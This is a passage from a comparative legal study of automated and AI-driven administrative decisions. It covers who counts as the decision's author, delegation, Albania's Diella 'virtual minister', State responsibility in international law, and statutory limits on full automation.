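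| | A mind behind each case | A mind behind the program | An objective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding fine from a rule-based program | No decision | Decision | Decision |
| Refusal of a grant by a learned model | No decision; the application is still open | Doubtful | Decision |
| Letter by a language model waiving interest | No decision | Probably no decision, unless officials had authorised such waivers | Decision, if it looks like a formal ruling by an office with the power to make one |

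It seems easy to find a human mind behind the speeding fine, because officials set the speed limit and the amounts, and the program applied them. But suppose a programmer types 700 euros instead of the 70 the rule sets. If the authority's will covers only the results that officials meant the program to produce, the authority can disown the mistake, as the Australian tax office disowned its letter. If its will covers whatever the program produces, the fine is a decision, but the "will" behind it is a formality, because nobody wanted anyone to pay 700 euros.

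The question is harder when the computer uses a learned model. A woman might apply for a grant to insulate her house, and a model trained on earlier applications might refuse it. Officials chose the training files and the score below which the model refuses, but none of them formulated the condition she failed. Arguably they intended to follow the model, but that does little to explain why she did not get the grant. If the law requires a human mind to have decided each case, her application is still pending, so she can press for an answer but has no refusal to appeal. Under an objective reading, the refusal counts as a decision and she can appeal at once.

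The third letter is like the one in Pintarich, except that no officer in Celantano's role was involved. Officials have told a language model to confirm payment plans, and it adds a sentence stating that no further interest is due. The officials never adopted that sentence or any rule that implies it. On an objective reading, whether this counts as a decision depends on the circumstances. A letter with the office's name, a file number, a sum and a deadline would look like a ruling, while a passing remark by a chatbot on a general information page hardly would.

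### The price of taking letters at face value

An objective reading protects the citizen best, because it depends on things the citizen can see. Pintarich could read the letter and check who had sent it, but he could not check what Celantano had been thinking. An objective reading also prevents an authority from benefiting by being less careful with its own letters.

The public bears part of the cost. If Kerr's view had prevailed, the tax office would have lost about A$318,000, the difference between Pintarich's debt in November 2014 and the sum he paid. A faulty sentence in a template or a language model's instructions could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed. But Kerr noted that Australian law sometimes lets an authority treat a decision with a serious legal error as if it had never been made. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to rely on this. An authority that does rely on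 it has to identify the error and defend its claim openly, which is fairer than denying that it ever made a decision.

Requiring a human mind can also harm citizens when the letter is unfavourable. Under that requirement, the driver with the 700-euro fine owes nothing. On an objective reading, the fine is a decision, and it may become final if she misses the deadline for challenging it. The Linz tribunal relied on a similar point when it objected that recipients would have to appeal to protect themselves. But the driver cannot tell whether an official looked at her case. If she ignores the fine and an official did, she may have lost her chance to contest it. For most people, a notice they can safely treat as a real decision is better than one that might have no legal effect.

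An objective reading does not by itself make anyone answerable for the program, which was the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's concern in 1988. The law can address this separately by requiring human control of the program for a decision to be lawful. The speeding fine would then count as a decision, but the driver could have it set aside if the authority had not controlled the program. The Austrian ruling of 2006 points this way, since its general principle concerns when automated decisions are permissible.

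The tribunal's worry about the skilled user of a word processor needs a different answer. A good forgery looks just like an official letter, so appearance alone cannot make a letter a public decision. The letter must also have come from an authority with the power to decide the matter.

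## Which public authority is the author of the decision?

The fee notice for the woman in Nuremberg comes from a computer at the Beitragsservice, the broadcasters' joint office. If she wants to challenge it in court, she has to sue Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian broadcaster, because the joint office has no legal personality. Under the broadcasting treaty, each regional broadcaster determines the arrears in its area and uses the joint office to do the work. This arrangement is older than full automation, and the states did not have to change it when they let a program issue the notices.

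Any legal system needs a way to identify which authority made a decision. A court cannot check whether an authority had the competence to decide until it knows which authority decided. Somebody has to appear as the defendant and produce the file. If the notice is wrong, an office must have the power to withdraw it, and if the program caused the error, somebody should also look for the other households that received the same wrong notice. An official whose carelessness caused the mistake may face disciplinary action, a claim for damages or, in some countries, prosecution.

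Although only people can be careless, an institution can defend a case and correct a mistake, so German law puts more weight on identifying the authority than the official. § 37 of the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a written decision to carry an official's signature or name, but a notice produced with the help of automatic devices may omit both. The notice must still identify the authority, because a written decision that does not show which authority issued it is void under § 44.

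### Statutes that settle the question in a sentence

*Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI* (Wolswinkel, 2022) compared reports from 24 members of the Council of Europe. Few European countries had by then legislated specifically on automated decisions. Where there is no special rule, the ordinary rule applies, and the decision belongs to whichever authority the law empowers to take it. Britain, Australia, Spain and Sweden have been more explicit about whose decision it is.

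| Provision | Operative words | Author of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | A decision may come from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" | The Secretary of State, that is, the minister |
| Australia, Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, section 6A | The program's decision is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary" | The Secretary, the official who heads the department |
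| Australia, Migration Act 1958, section 495A | The Minister "is taken to have" made the program's decision | The Minister |
| Spain, Law 40/2015, Article 41 | The administration must name the body "responsable a efectos de impugnación" (answerable for the purposes of a challenge) | The body named in advance |
| Sweden, Administrative Procedure Act of 2017, section 28 | One official may decide, several may decide jointly, or the decision may be "automatiserat" (automated) | The authority, with no official named |

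The British clause builds on an older rule about ministers. In *Carltona* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal held that officials may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, because no minister could take all these decisions personally and the minister answers to Parliament for them. Section 2 allows a computer, as well as an official, to make the decision itself if an officer is responsible for operating the computer. That officer may run the computer without knowing much about the benefit rules it applies.

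The Australian clauses are *deeming provisions* in the strict sense: the law treats something as true although everyone knows that it isn't. If a program grants a visa, the law treats the Minister as having granted it, even if the Minister took no part. The court then knows whose competence to examine, and the applicant knows whose decision to challenge. The fiction also fills the gap that *Pintarich* exposed, because a decision no longer depends on whether anyone reached a conclusion.

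Both clauses apply only to programs that the Secretary or Minister has arranged to use and keeps under control. If a department used a program without such an arrangement, somebody could argue that its outputs were not decisions, reopening the old dispute. The fiction also doesn't help identify who made a mistake, because it attributes the decision to the Minister even if someone else mistyped an age limit. The Migration Act goes a little further on correction, with a companion section that lets the Minister replace certain computer-based decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant but does not require it.

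Spain's Article 41 covers administrative action carried out entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a public employee. Before using a system for such action, the administration must designate the body or bodies competent for its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing it and its source code. The administration must also name the body that is responsible when a decision is challenged. If a program refuses rent support to a family because it counts a child's grant as income, the family appeals against that body, which can find out who wrote the specification.

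The drawback is that each body may have done exactly its own part. One office specified that the program should count all income, another programmed this faithfully, and a third confirmed that the program met the specification. The body that defends the refusal may have had no say in any of these steps. Article 41 also sets no express consequence for failing to name these bodies, so the courts must decide whether a refusal remains valid if nobody named them.

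Sweden dealt with automated decisions through one word in the Act. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (2025), observe that growing interest in automation has led to only minor changes in Swedish administrative law. One word may be enough for an appeal, because the authority is the opposing party whether or not a person made the decision. But the Act also requires the record of a written decision to show who made it, and an automated decision has no name to record. In Finland, which shares much of Sweden's legal tradition, the missing name became a constitutional problem.

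### Finland and the manager who answered for everything

Under section 118 of Finland's Constitution, civil servants are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Members of a board are responsible for decisions they supported. The official who presents a case to the decision-maker is also responsible for the decision, unless they record an objection. Anyone whose rights an official violates can demand that the official be punished and can claim damages from the official or the public body. These rules all assume that a person did something in the particular case.

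Finnish authorities that automated their decisions first tried to make particular people liable for them. The immigration service proposed making the manager of the service concerned liable for its automated decisions. In 2019 Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which examines whether bills comply with the Constitution, called this solution formal and artificial. The tax administration had similarly made "process owners" liable in every case. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of official conduct, found the link between these people and the decisions too indirect to satisfy the Constitution.

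Suppose a program refuses 4,000 applications because somebody entered the wrong income limit. The manager did not enter the limit or see the applications, and may have had no way to spot the mistake. A court could hardly convict the manager. If the law makes only the manager liable, then in practice nobody is liable, even though the manager is formally in charge.

The legislation of 2023 therefore had to do more than choose a better-placed manager. It added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act and another, chapter 6a, to the Act on Information Management in Public Administration, which governs how authorities put such processes into use. As Mäntylä and colleagues describe the reform, it ties liability to the different stages and tasks of automation:

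- The authority must document the program's rules clearly and fully enough to prove that they are lawful, and show how it has ruled out unlawful discrimination.
- It must test the system and monitor the quality of the results.
- It must record how it has divided these tasks, so that it is clear who prepared the process, who took the decisions about it and who checked its quality.
- Public-sector employees who are not civil servants have the same criminal liability as civil servants when they carry out these tasks.

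The last rule extends beyond civil servants because many of the people who develop and maintain public computer systems in Finland are not civil servants. Recording who does what also protects the staff. The government reasoned that everyone should know which legal duties are theirs, and that duties in software development are typically unclear unless they are written down.

Responsibility for the 4,000 refusals could now fall on the employee who approved the income limit without comparing it with the statute, or on the one who was supposed to test it and didn't. A supervisor who saw refusals double in a week and did nothing might also be liable. Each would answer for their own task, not for refusing a particular applicant. If they all worked carefully and still missed the error, there may be no offence. The applicants would then have to rely on correction of the decisions and on the liability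 of the public body.

This improves on the process owner because it connects liability with something a person did. It also depends on who may write the rules. Chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act, the new chapter on automated decisions, permits only rule-based programs, so the authority can look up who approved the income limit. With a learned model, a record of tasks would show who trained and tested it, but nobody would have approved the particular reason for a refusal.

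The constitutional lawyer Markku Suksi has argued that section 118 requires human involvement, so the law cannot be neutral about technology. Mäntylä and colleagues adopt this reading. It fits the Finnish reform if "involvement" includes building and supervising the program. Otherwise the new chapters, which allow decisions in which no civil servant takes part, would be hard to reconcile with the Constitution. The paperwork could also become a formality, since six signatures on a form are no better than one process owner if the people signing had no time to look at the rules.

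### Has the authority given its power away?

Delegation means that an authority transfers the exercise of its power to somebody else. Public law usually restricts this, because the legislature chose a particular authority for a reason. If using a program amounts to delegation, an authority needs permission to use one even when every output is correct.

Some scholars argue that an authority that fully automates its decisions has in effect handed over the power it received, because, as Wolswinkel sets out their reasoning, it no longer has meaningful oversight. On this view, officials must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must have considered all the relevant data, and must be able to show that their oversight was more than a token gesture. If this standard is taken literally, no fully automated decision could meet it, because no official considers the data in any individual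 case. The argument is therefore best understood as a demand for a statute, since a legislature that chose the authority can also allow it to use a program.

Where no statute authorises automation, the other side can point out that the law often does not expressly exclude it either. According to Wolswinkel, one might see this as the legislature's implicit consent. That argument seems weak for older statutes, because a parliament that gave a power to "the director" in 1965 probably did not consider whether the director might leave every case to a machine.

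The European literature calls this transfer "cyber-delegation", a term Herwig Hofmann has applied to the administration of the European Union. Hubková (2024) uses the term in *EU Administrative Decision-Making Delegated to Machines*, but says that the systems receive no real power to decide on their own. She adds that officials nevertheless trust them to produce correct results, which may form the core of the final decision. She also cites Maja Brkan for the point, close to Bull's, that people remain behind the program, and doubts that administrative decisions can accurately be called fully automated.

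In law, a program is better seen as a tool of the competent authority than as its delegate. A delegate must be able to hold a power, receive instructions and answer for breaking them, and a program can do none of these in any legal sense. If the authority could delegate its power to a program, the citizen would face a decision-maker that nobody could sue, and the authority could plead that it had not decided. Treating the program as a tool keeps the authority answerable in court.

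The supplier poses the difficulty because a company, unlike a program, can be a delegate. Suppose a statute obliges a town to pay "reasonable" heating costs. The town buys its benefits software from a company whose analyst sets the ceiling at 90 euros a month. Nobody at the town hall chose this figure or knows that it exists. Wolswinkel reports the general view that public bodies remain responsible for decisions based on systems they have contracted out. The town is therefore the right defendant, but the company, not the town, has exercised the town's power over heating costs.

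A court can deal with this by asking the town why the ceiling is 90 euros. If an official compared the figure with local prices and approved it, the town used the software as a tool. If the town can only answer that the software came that way, an outsider has made the rule without any authority to do so. The same problem arises without full automation when an official approves a supplier's recommendations one by one but cannot check them.

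### American rules for delegates and officers

In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a US federal appeals court reviewed a Federal Communications Commission order that left certain decisions about telephone competition to state regulators. The court held that an agency is presumed to be allowed to delegate decisions to its subordinates, but may not delegate them to outside bodies unless Congress has affirmatively authorised it. Using a program that the agency's own staff write and control looks more like delegating to subordinates, while using a model that a company owns, updates and keeps secret is closer to delegating to an outside body.

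Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), argued that existing doctrine can accommodate even machine-learning models. They compared such a model to the measuring instruments agencies have long used. The model's users must also state its objective mathematically, which can be more exact than the broad instructions Congress gives to agencies. The comparison works well for a model that estimates a fact, such as how likely a factory is to exceed an emissions limit, but less well for one whose output is itself the penalty, because measuring instruments do not impose penalties.

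A separate argument concerns public office. The US Constitution prescribes how "Officers of the United States" are appointed, for example by the President or the head of a department. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the administrative law judges of the SEC, the financial regulator, were officers because they held a continuing position and exercised significant authority. The judge who heard Lucia's case had not been properly appointed, so Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a different judge. If a program took over such a judge's work, a litigant could object that it exercised significant authority without having been appointed. Appointing the program would not cure the defect, because the Constitution also requires executive officers to bind themselves by oath or affirmation.

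The government can reply that the program holds no office and that the authority remains with the person who put it into service. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that certain patent judges had too much unreviewable power for officials in their position, and made their rulings subject to review by the head of the patent office. This suggests that a program would be easier to defend if a properly appointed officer could review and replace its results than if nobody in the agency could change them. But these cases concerned people, so they are only a guide to how an American court might treat software.

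### Diella, a minister who cannot sign

Albania has come closest to giving a computer program public office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's online portal, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". An avatar in traditional dress later addressed parliament by video and called itself "constitutional".

On 12 September President Bajram Begaj issued decree no. 331, which appointed Rama as prime minister. Article 2 also made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of Diella. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, which gives this translation, refers to a ministry of artificial intelligence, whereas DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) translates the term as a virtual minister. Three days later decree no. 333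 appointed sixteen ministers, and Diella was not among them. The new ministers took their oath with a hand on the Constitution. The Albanian Government's published cabinet list mentions Diella only in the entry for Rama.

According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the President's office explained that Article 2 assigned the prime minister a specific function. The president therefore signed, and another human being received the responsibility. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister had no basis in the Constitution, because the office cannot be separated from a physical person who answers to citizens. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* reports that Rama himself gave up the claim that the program governs when he said "We decide for her" at the launch of a platform for start-up grants.

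Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In the text printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court stated that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It derived this from the rule of law.

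The court's full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity, used to process data in public procurement. The rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. It was not a ministry either, since it had no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. According to the headline of 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), creating the platform fell within the prime minister's competence.

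This is the tool theory in its purest form, but the ruling is less of an endorsement of the decrees than it may appear. The court found that none of the three procedures it considered allowed it to examine them:

- It could not review them as general rules, because they had a legal effect only on Rama.
- It could not treat the case as a dispute about powers between State organs, because the members of parliament were not a party to any such dispute.
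- It could not examine whether Diella was eligible for office, because there was no office-holder.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. The majority's reasoning has the odd consequence that the title of minister is harder to challenge in court the less legal substance it has.

Little is known about what Diella does. In February 2026 an IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, oversees the system. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. These are allegations and don't show that anyone manipulated Diella, but they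 illustrate why it matters who controls a program that is supposed to be incorruptible, since the people who run it could be bribed.

If a road builder loses a contract because Diella ranks its bid second, it cannot sue Diella and must instead challenge the public body that awarded the contract. Under the court's reasoning, that body cannot defend itself by arguing that its power had passed to the program. If a software fault caused the wrong ranking, the body may be unable to fix the fault itself and may have to ask AKSHI to do it. Rama is responsible for the "functioning" of Diella, but the decree gives him no power to award the contract and does not specify whether he must correct the fault, pay for it or only answer questions about it in parliament.

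## Is a computer's decision an act of the State in international law?

Domestic law divides a State into authorities with separate powers, so a road builder who loses an Albanian contract because faulty software misranked the bids has to find the right public body to challenge. If the builder is Italian and a treaty entitles Italian firms to equal treatment, Italy can complain to Albania without knowing which office ran the software, because international law treats a State as a single legal person. Italy would still have to show that the ranking was an act of Albania, and the rules for attributing acts to a State refer to human beings.

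### Two conditions for responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the 59 Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but most of them reflect customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what States generally do and accept as binding. Treaties and other rules set out a State's duties, such as protecting foreign embassies. The Articles determine when a State is responsible for breaching a duty and what it then owes.

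A State commits a wrongful act if an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). According to the commentary, neither damage nor an intention to harm is generally required, though a particular treaty may require either.

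Article 4 attributes to the State whatever its organs do in their official capacity. The International Law Commission's commentary (2007) explains that this covers every branch and level of government, down to local mayors and police officers. Article 5 adds outside bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as private prison guards or an airline with powers of immigration control. Under Article 7, the official conduct of these organs and bodies counts as the State's even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

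The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 2 makes it difficult to classify a computer's decision as an act of the State. The Commission explains that a State cannot act by itself, so every act of the State must involve an act or omission by a person or group.

### A visa refused by a program

In a hypothetical case, a treaty entitles citizens of two countries to work in each other's country for a year if they are aged 18 to 35 and have a return ticket and 3,000 euros in savings. A 33-year-old carpenter meets all the conditions and applies online. The visa office's program refuses her within a minute because a programmer entered 30 as the upper age limit. Nobody at the office sees her application.

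The visa office is a State organ and used the program to do its own work, so the refusal is attributable to the State under Article 4. The refusal also breaches the treaty, which entitled the carpenter to a visa. The treaty doesn't require intent, so the refusal is a breach even though nobody meant to break the treaty. Her home country can demand that the refusals stop and that the other State make reparation. It can also demand assurances that the error will not recur, if the circumstances call for them.

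Other Articles would apply if the facts were different. If the program had correctly applied a domestic statute that set the limit at 30, the State would still be responsible, because under Article 3 a State cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach. If the minister had ordered the office to correct the limit and the staff had forgotten, Article 7 would apply. If a private company ran the whole procedure and the law empowered it to refuse visas, its refusals would count as acts of the State under Article 5. If the company only sold the software, it would exercise no public authority, and the refusal would still be the office's act.

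A domestic court might also hold that the refusal was not a decision because no official had considered it, as the Linz tribunal held about an Austrian tax surcharge. That would hardly help the State, because the carpenter would still have no visa, and failing to grant one that the treaty requires is an omission by the State. Whenever a treaty obliges a State to grant something, her country can therefore rely on the failure to grant it without proving that a computer "acted". This argument is less useful against an automatic fine or expulsion order, where the complaint is about something the State did.

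The refusal might also rest on another country's data. If a foreign police database wrongly lists the carpenter's passport as stolen, the State that refused her is responsible for its own refusal. The State that supplied the entry may also be responsible, if supplying it breached one of that State's own obligations. Zigane similarly asks, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, which State is accountable, for what and to whom, when an AI application selects a target in war and civilians are killed. The central part of the EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, belongs to the Union itself. The Articles do not cover the responsibility of international organisations, so a claim against the Union would need other rules.

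### What the human being has to do

The commentary requires a human being to be involved, but it does not expressly require that person to have considered the individual case. People at the visa office ordered the program, put it into service and left it running. Scholars disagree about how closely such acts must be connected to the result, and most of them write about weapons.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that even a weapon whose behaviour its user cannot predict is only a tool of that user. If soldiers deploy it and it hits the wrong target, she attributes the attack to their State because they were performing a task of the State. In her view, nobody has to prove that a particular human act caused the breach. She relies on Roberto Ago, who laid the groundwork for the Articles on State Responsibility and wrote that attribution had "nothing to do with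 a link of natural causality".

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, thinks that human conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. She therefore looks for the person who had real influence on the outcome:

- If an operator genuinely controls the system, the operator's conduct is enough.
- If the system runs by itself once activated, the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits.
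- If an operator approves recommendations without being able to assess them properly, responsibility may rest on the conduct of those who adopted the system.
- If a future system became so independent that its link to any human was too weak, it could perhaps count as an agent acting under the State's direction or control, which Article 8 covers.

The visa program fits Boutin's description of a system that runs by itself once activated. She and Gaeta would both attribute the refusal of the carpenter's visa to the State, but for different reasons.

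Gaeta objects that if the decision to deploy a system is a sufficient link to the State in the other cases, it should also suffice for the most independent system. This is a good objection, and Boutin's account does not really explain where the link would break. But Boutin proposes Article 8 for the fully autonomous system and finds no responsibility gap for States. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), an essay by Rohit Gupta, is therefore mistaken when it says that she absolves the State in that case.

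The commentary gives both of them some support. It calls attribution a normative operation, which favours Gaeta, because it means that a legal rule rather than a chain of physical causes connects the act with the State. But it also says that the event must be "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the State. The difference could matter if a criminal broke into the visa system and made it refuse everyone with a certain surname. Although the office had deployed the program, it would be odd to say that the office was using it to refuse these people, whereas a mistyped age limit raises no such doubt. The applicants' home countries would have a better case if they complained that the office had failed to protect the system or correct the refusals.

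Not all the law on weapons applies to civil administration. A treaty on armed conflict makes a State responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and some commentators think this includes acts they commit as private individuals. No comparable rule applies to visa officers, but the carpenter's country doesn't need one because Article 4 already covers the office's official conduct.

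Statements by States also support treating the system as a tool. The *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI, which Gupta quotes, affirms that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". A government that accepts this principle for military AI would find it difficult to reject it for civilian decisions such as granting visas.

### Could the program itself be an organ?

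Jaemin Lee, whose work Gupta discusses, argues that the terms "organ" and "entity" in the Articles may be wide enough to include an AI system to which a State has delegated authority. Under Article 4, an organ includes any person or entity that has that status in the State's internal law. If a statute made a program the country's visa authority, then on Lee's reading the program's refusals would be directly attributable to the State, without identifying the people behind it.

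Magdalena Pacholska proposes something similar for a narrower group of systems. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022), she finds that existing military AI raises no unique problems of State responsibility. But if States ever fielded lethal systems that could change their own rules of operation, she would treat those systems as State agents, much like organs. This would prevent a State from escaping responsibility by showing that none of its officials had foreseen what the system would do.

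The text of the Articles gives this little support. In the commentary, "person or entity" means any natural or legal person, and the examples are an office holder, a department and a commission. A program is none of these. Albania's Constitutional Court described even Diella, a program with the title of minister, as software without legal capacity. Gupta reads the references to organs, entities and groups as ways of identifying the people behind the conduct. According to him, Pacholska accepts that her proposal describes what the law should be, not what it is.

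If Gaeta is right, treating a program as an organ would also add little, because the State is already responsible for what its organs do with their tools. Boutin's suggestion to apply Article 8 may even offer less protection. Gaeta points out that Article 7, the rule on exceeding authority, applies to organs and empowered bodies but not to those who merely act under a State's direction or control. Treating a program as a directed agent would therefore create doubt about the State's responsibility for unexpected results, which are the results people want a new rule to cover. Boutin also has reservations about this approach, because it implies that software can be an independent agent.

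International law has traditionally traced responsibility to human actors, at least indirectly. Burchardt (2023) writes in *Does Digitalization Change International Law Structurally?* that attributing automated acts directly to the State would broaden this approach. It would also loosen the rule, because a claimant could establish responsibility without pointing to any human conduct.

Whether this would be a loss depends on the purpose of responsibility, which Burchardt thinks lawyers will have to reconsider in each field. Criminal law punishes people, so it can hardly do without them. A State's duty to grant the carpenter her visa and repair the harm doesn't depend on finding a guilty official. But if nobody has to ask who set the age limit, the State may pay compensation without correcting the error in the program.

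States could settle the matter by treaty, using space law as a model. *From Outer Space to Algorithms* (Gawłowicz, 2026) draws lessons for AI in public administration from international responsibility regimes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes States responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. Under a 1972 convention, a State that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. A treaty could similarly make States responsible for every result of the systems they use to exercise public power. Boutin discusses this kind of strict liability for military AI and notes that it would require new rules.

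### Responsibility before the first refusal

A State may also breach its obligations while developing or buying a system. Boutin argues that States must build their international obligations into military AI from the start, test it, and stop or redesign any system that cannot comply. A State that buys from a company must actively seek the information it needs, and wilful blindness is no excuse. She considers many of her arguments relevant beyond the military.

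They carry over only where a suitable obligation exists. A treaty on armed conflict requires States to review new weapons before using them, but there is no general equivalent for visa software. Buying a program with the wrong age limit does not breach the carpenter's treaty until the State fails to give someone a visa. Human rights treaties also oblige States to take active steps to secure people's rights, so a ministry that let a program stop disability benefits without ever testing it might breach such a treaty both by failing to test the program and through its wrong decisions.

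The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to take measures to keep AI systems consistent with the parties' human rights obligations throughout the systems' life cycle. Gupta regrets the convention's exceptions for national defence and national security, which limit its use against weapons. These exceptions should matter less for decisions about taxes and benefits, though a government might invoke national security to defend a visa program.

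Gupta prefers duties of care to treating fully autonomous systems as State organs. He admits, however, that under such duties a State can plead that it did its best and could not foresee what an opaque system would do. Attributing the refusal itself to the State is therefore more useful to the carpenter, since the treaty entitles her to a visa however carefully the office tested its program.

The State might try to rely on *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force beyond its control that makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Gaeta doubts that the use of autonomous weapons could easily meet the strict conditions for this defence. A visa office would have an even weaker case, since an official could issue the visa by hand.

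### When a breach depends on what somebody knew or wanted

The absence of an official matters more when the obligation depends on a state of mind. The Genocide Convention covers certain acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Suppose a ministry's program denies food rations to one ethnic group and people starve. The denial is attributable to the State in the same way as the carpenter's refusal. But the program has no intent, so a court would have to find the intent in the people who designed it, or in those who saw what it did and kept it running to destroy the group. If they were only careless, the State has not committed genocide, though it may have breached other obligations.

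Other treaties also cover results. The UN convention on racial discrimination covers distinctions based on race or ethnic origin that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's rights. A State could therefore be in breach if a learned model refused applicants housing aid because of their ethnic origin, even if nobody intended this.

Courts can sometimes infer from the circumstances what a State knew. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. By similar reasoning, a visa office that received monthly figures showing that every applicant over 30 had failed could hardly claim not to know, even if nobody had read the figures closely.

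It is harder to decide whether a State knows something about one person. The International Court of Justice held in *Avena* (2004) that the police must tell an arrested foreigner about the right to contact a consulate once they realise, or have grounds to think, that the person is foreign. If a police database records the person's nationality but no officer opens the entry, it is debatable whether the police have such grounds. The better answer seems to be that they do, because otherwise a State could avoid the duty by not looking at its own records.

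Some duties also presuppose a human in a particular role. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges States to require a ship's master to help people in distress. Gaeta mentions a debate about whether this covers an autonomous ship with no master on board. Similarly, a treaty might entitle every visa applicant to an interview with a consular officer. Refusing an applicant automatically would then breach the treaty, even if she met none of the conditions for a visa.

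*Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) addresses these questions of intention and causation. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) finds that international law increasingly relies on objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability. These criteria suit a cyberattack, where someone has to link a piece of code to a blackout. In the carpenter's case they matter mainly for compensation. If her country claims the wages she lost, it has to show that she would have earned them but for the refusal, and that the loss was direct and foreseeable enough for the State to have to pay.

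### Can programs help to make customary law?

Customary law requires a general practice among States and their acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Burchardt reports Nicholas Tsagourias's suggestion that, in the use of force, the activities of autonomous systems could count towards both. She adds that automated decisions may also contribute to State practice in other fields, such as migration. States would lose some of their power over lawmaking, but she calls this loss self-inflicted because people within the State choose to use the systems. She notes that other scholars are sceptical.

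Practice is the easier of the two elements to assess. If fifty States programmed their border systems to admit ships' crews without visas, the admissions would be conduct of those States, just as if officers had stamped each passport. However, the number of admissions could be misleading, because a million identical results from one program may reflect a single choice by a ministry, whereas a million decisions by officers would show that many people had followed the same rule.

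Acceptance as law is harder to find in a program's output. A State may admit ships' crews because it believes the law requires this or because its ports need the business, and the program would produce the same result either way. For a rule-based program, lawyers can look for the reason in the ministry's instructions or its statements to other governments. For a learned model's decisions, there may be no such reason. The model might begin to refuse most applicants from a certain region without any official having chosen or even noticed this. Those refusals could still breach a treaty, but they would be poor evidence that the State believed it had a legal right to refuse these people.

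Other States' reactions also matter, since their silence can help show that they accept a practice as law. A government can object to a published visa rule, but it may never discover a pattern hidden in another country's software, in which case its silence would not be evidence of acceptance.

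## When does the law allow a decision without a human?

A refusal issued by a program can count as a particular authority's decision and bind the State internationally, yet still be unlawful because no official made it. A German authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, finds the opposite approach in the United Kingdom, where a logic of "negative authorisation" lets authorities use software for their ordinary work unless human rights law, data protection law or the common law prevents it. Most of the eleven legal systems she compares have no general legal basis for automation.

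Some legislatures and courts bar fully automated decisions that involve discretion, and others bar certain kinds of software from making decisions alone. Canada's limits depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Data protection law also applies.

### Decisions that involve discretion

Germany's § 35a allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits full automation for that type of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, one purpose of the section was to have the legislature, not the administration, choose the suitable procedures. Seven German states have copied the section into their own laws. The rules for tax and social benefits are less strict, and Bavaria adopted a different rule in 2022.

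| Provision | Must a further provision allow it? | Which cases stay with officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, § 35a Administrative Procedure Act | Yes | Those that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation |
| Germany, § 155(4) tax code | No, but it covers only tax assessment | Those that give a reason for an official to handle them |
| Germany, § 31a Social Code, Book X | No | Those that give a reason for an official to handle them |
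| Bavaria, Article 5(2) Digital Act | No | None expressly, but authorities must check their algorithms regularly and offer advice and hearings in person |
| South Korea, Article 20 General Act on Public Administration | Yes, an Act of parliament | Those that involve discretion |

The tax and social rules allow more automated decisions as software improves. If a program can read scanned receipts, for example, officials will have a reason to step in on fewer tax returns. The same improvement makes no difference under § 35a, where the test is whether the decision involves discretion.

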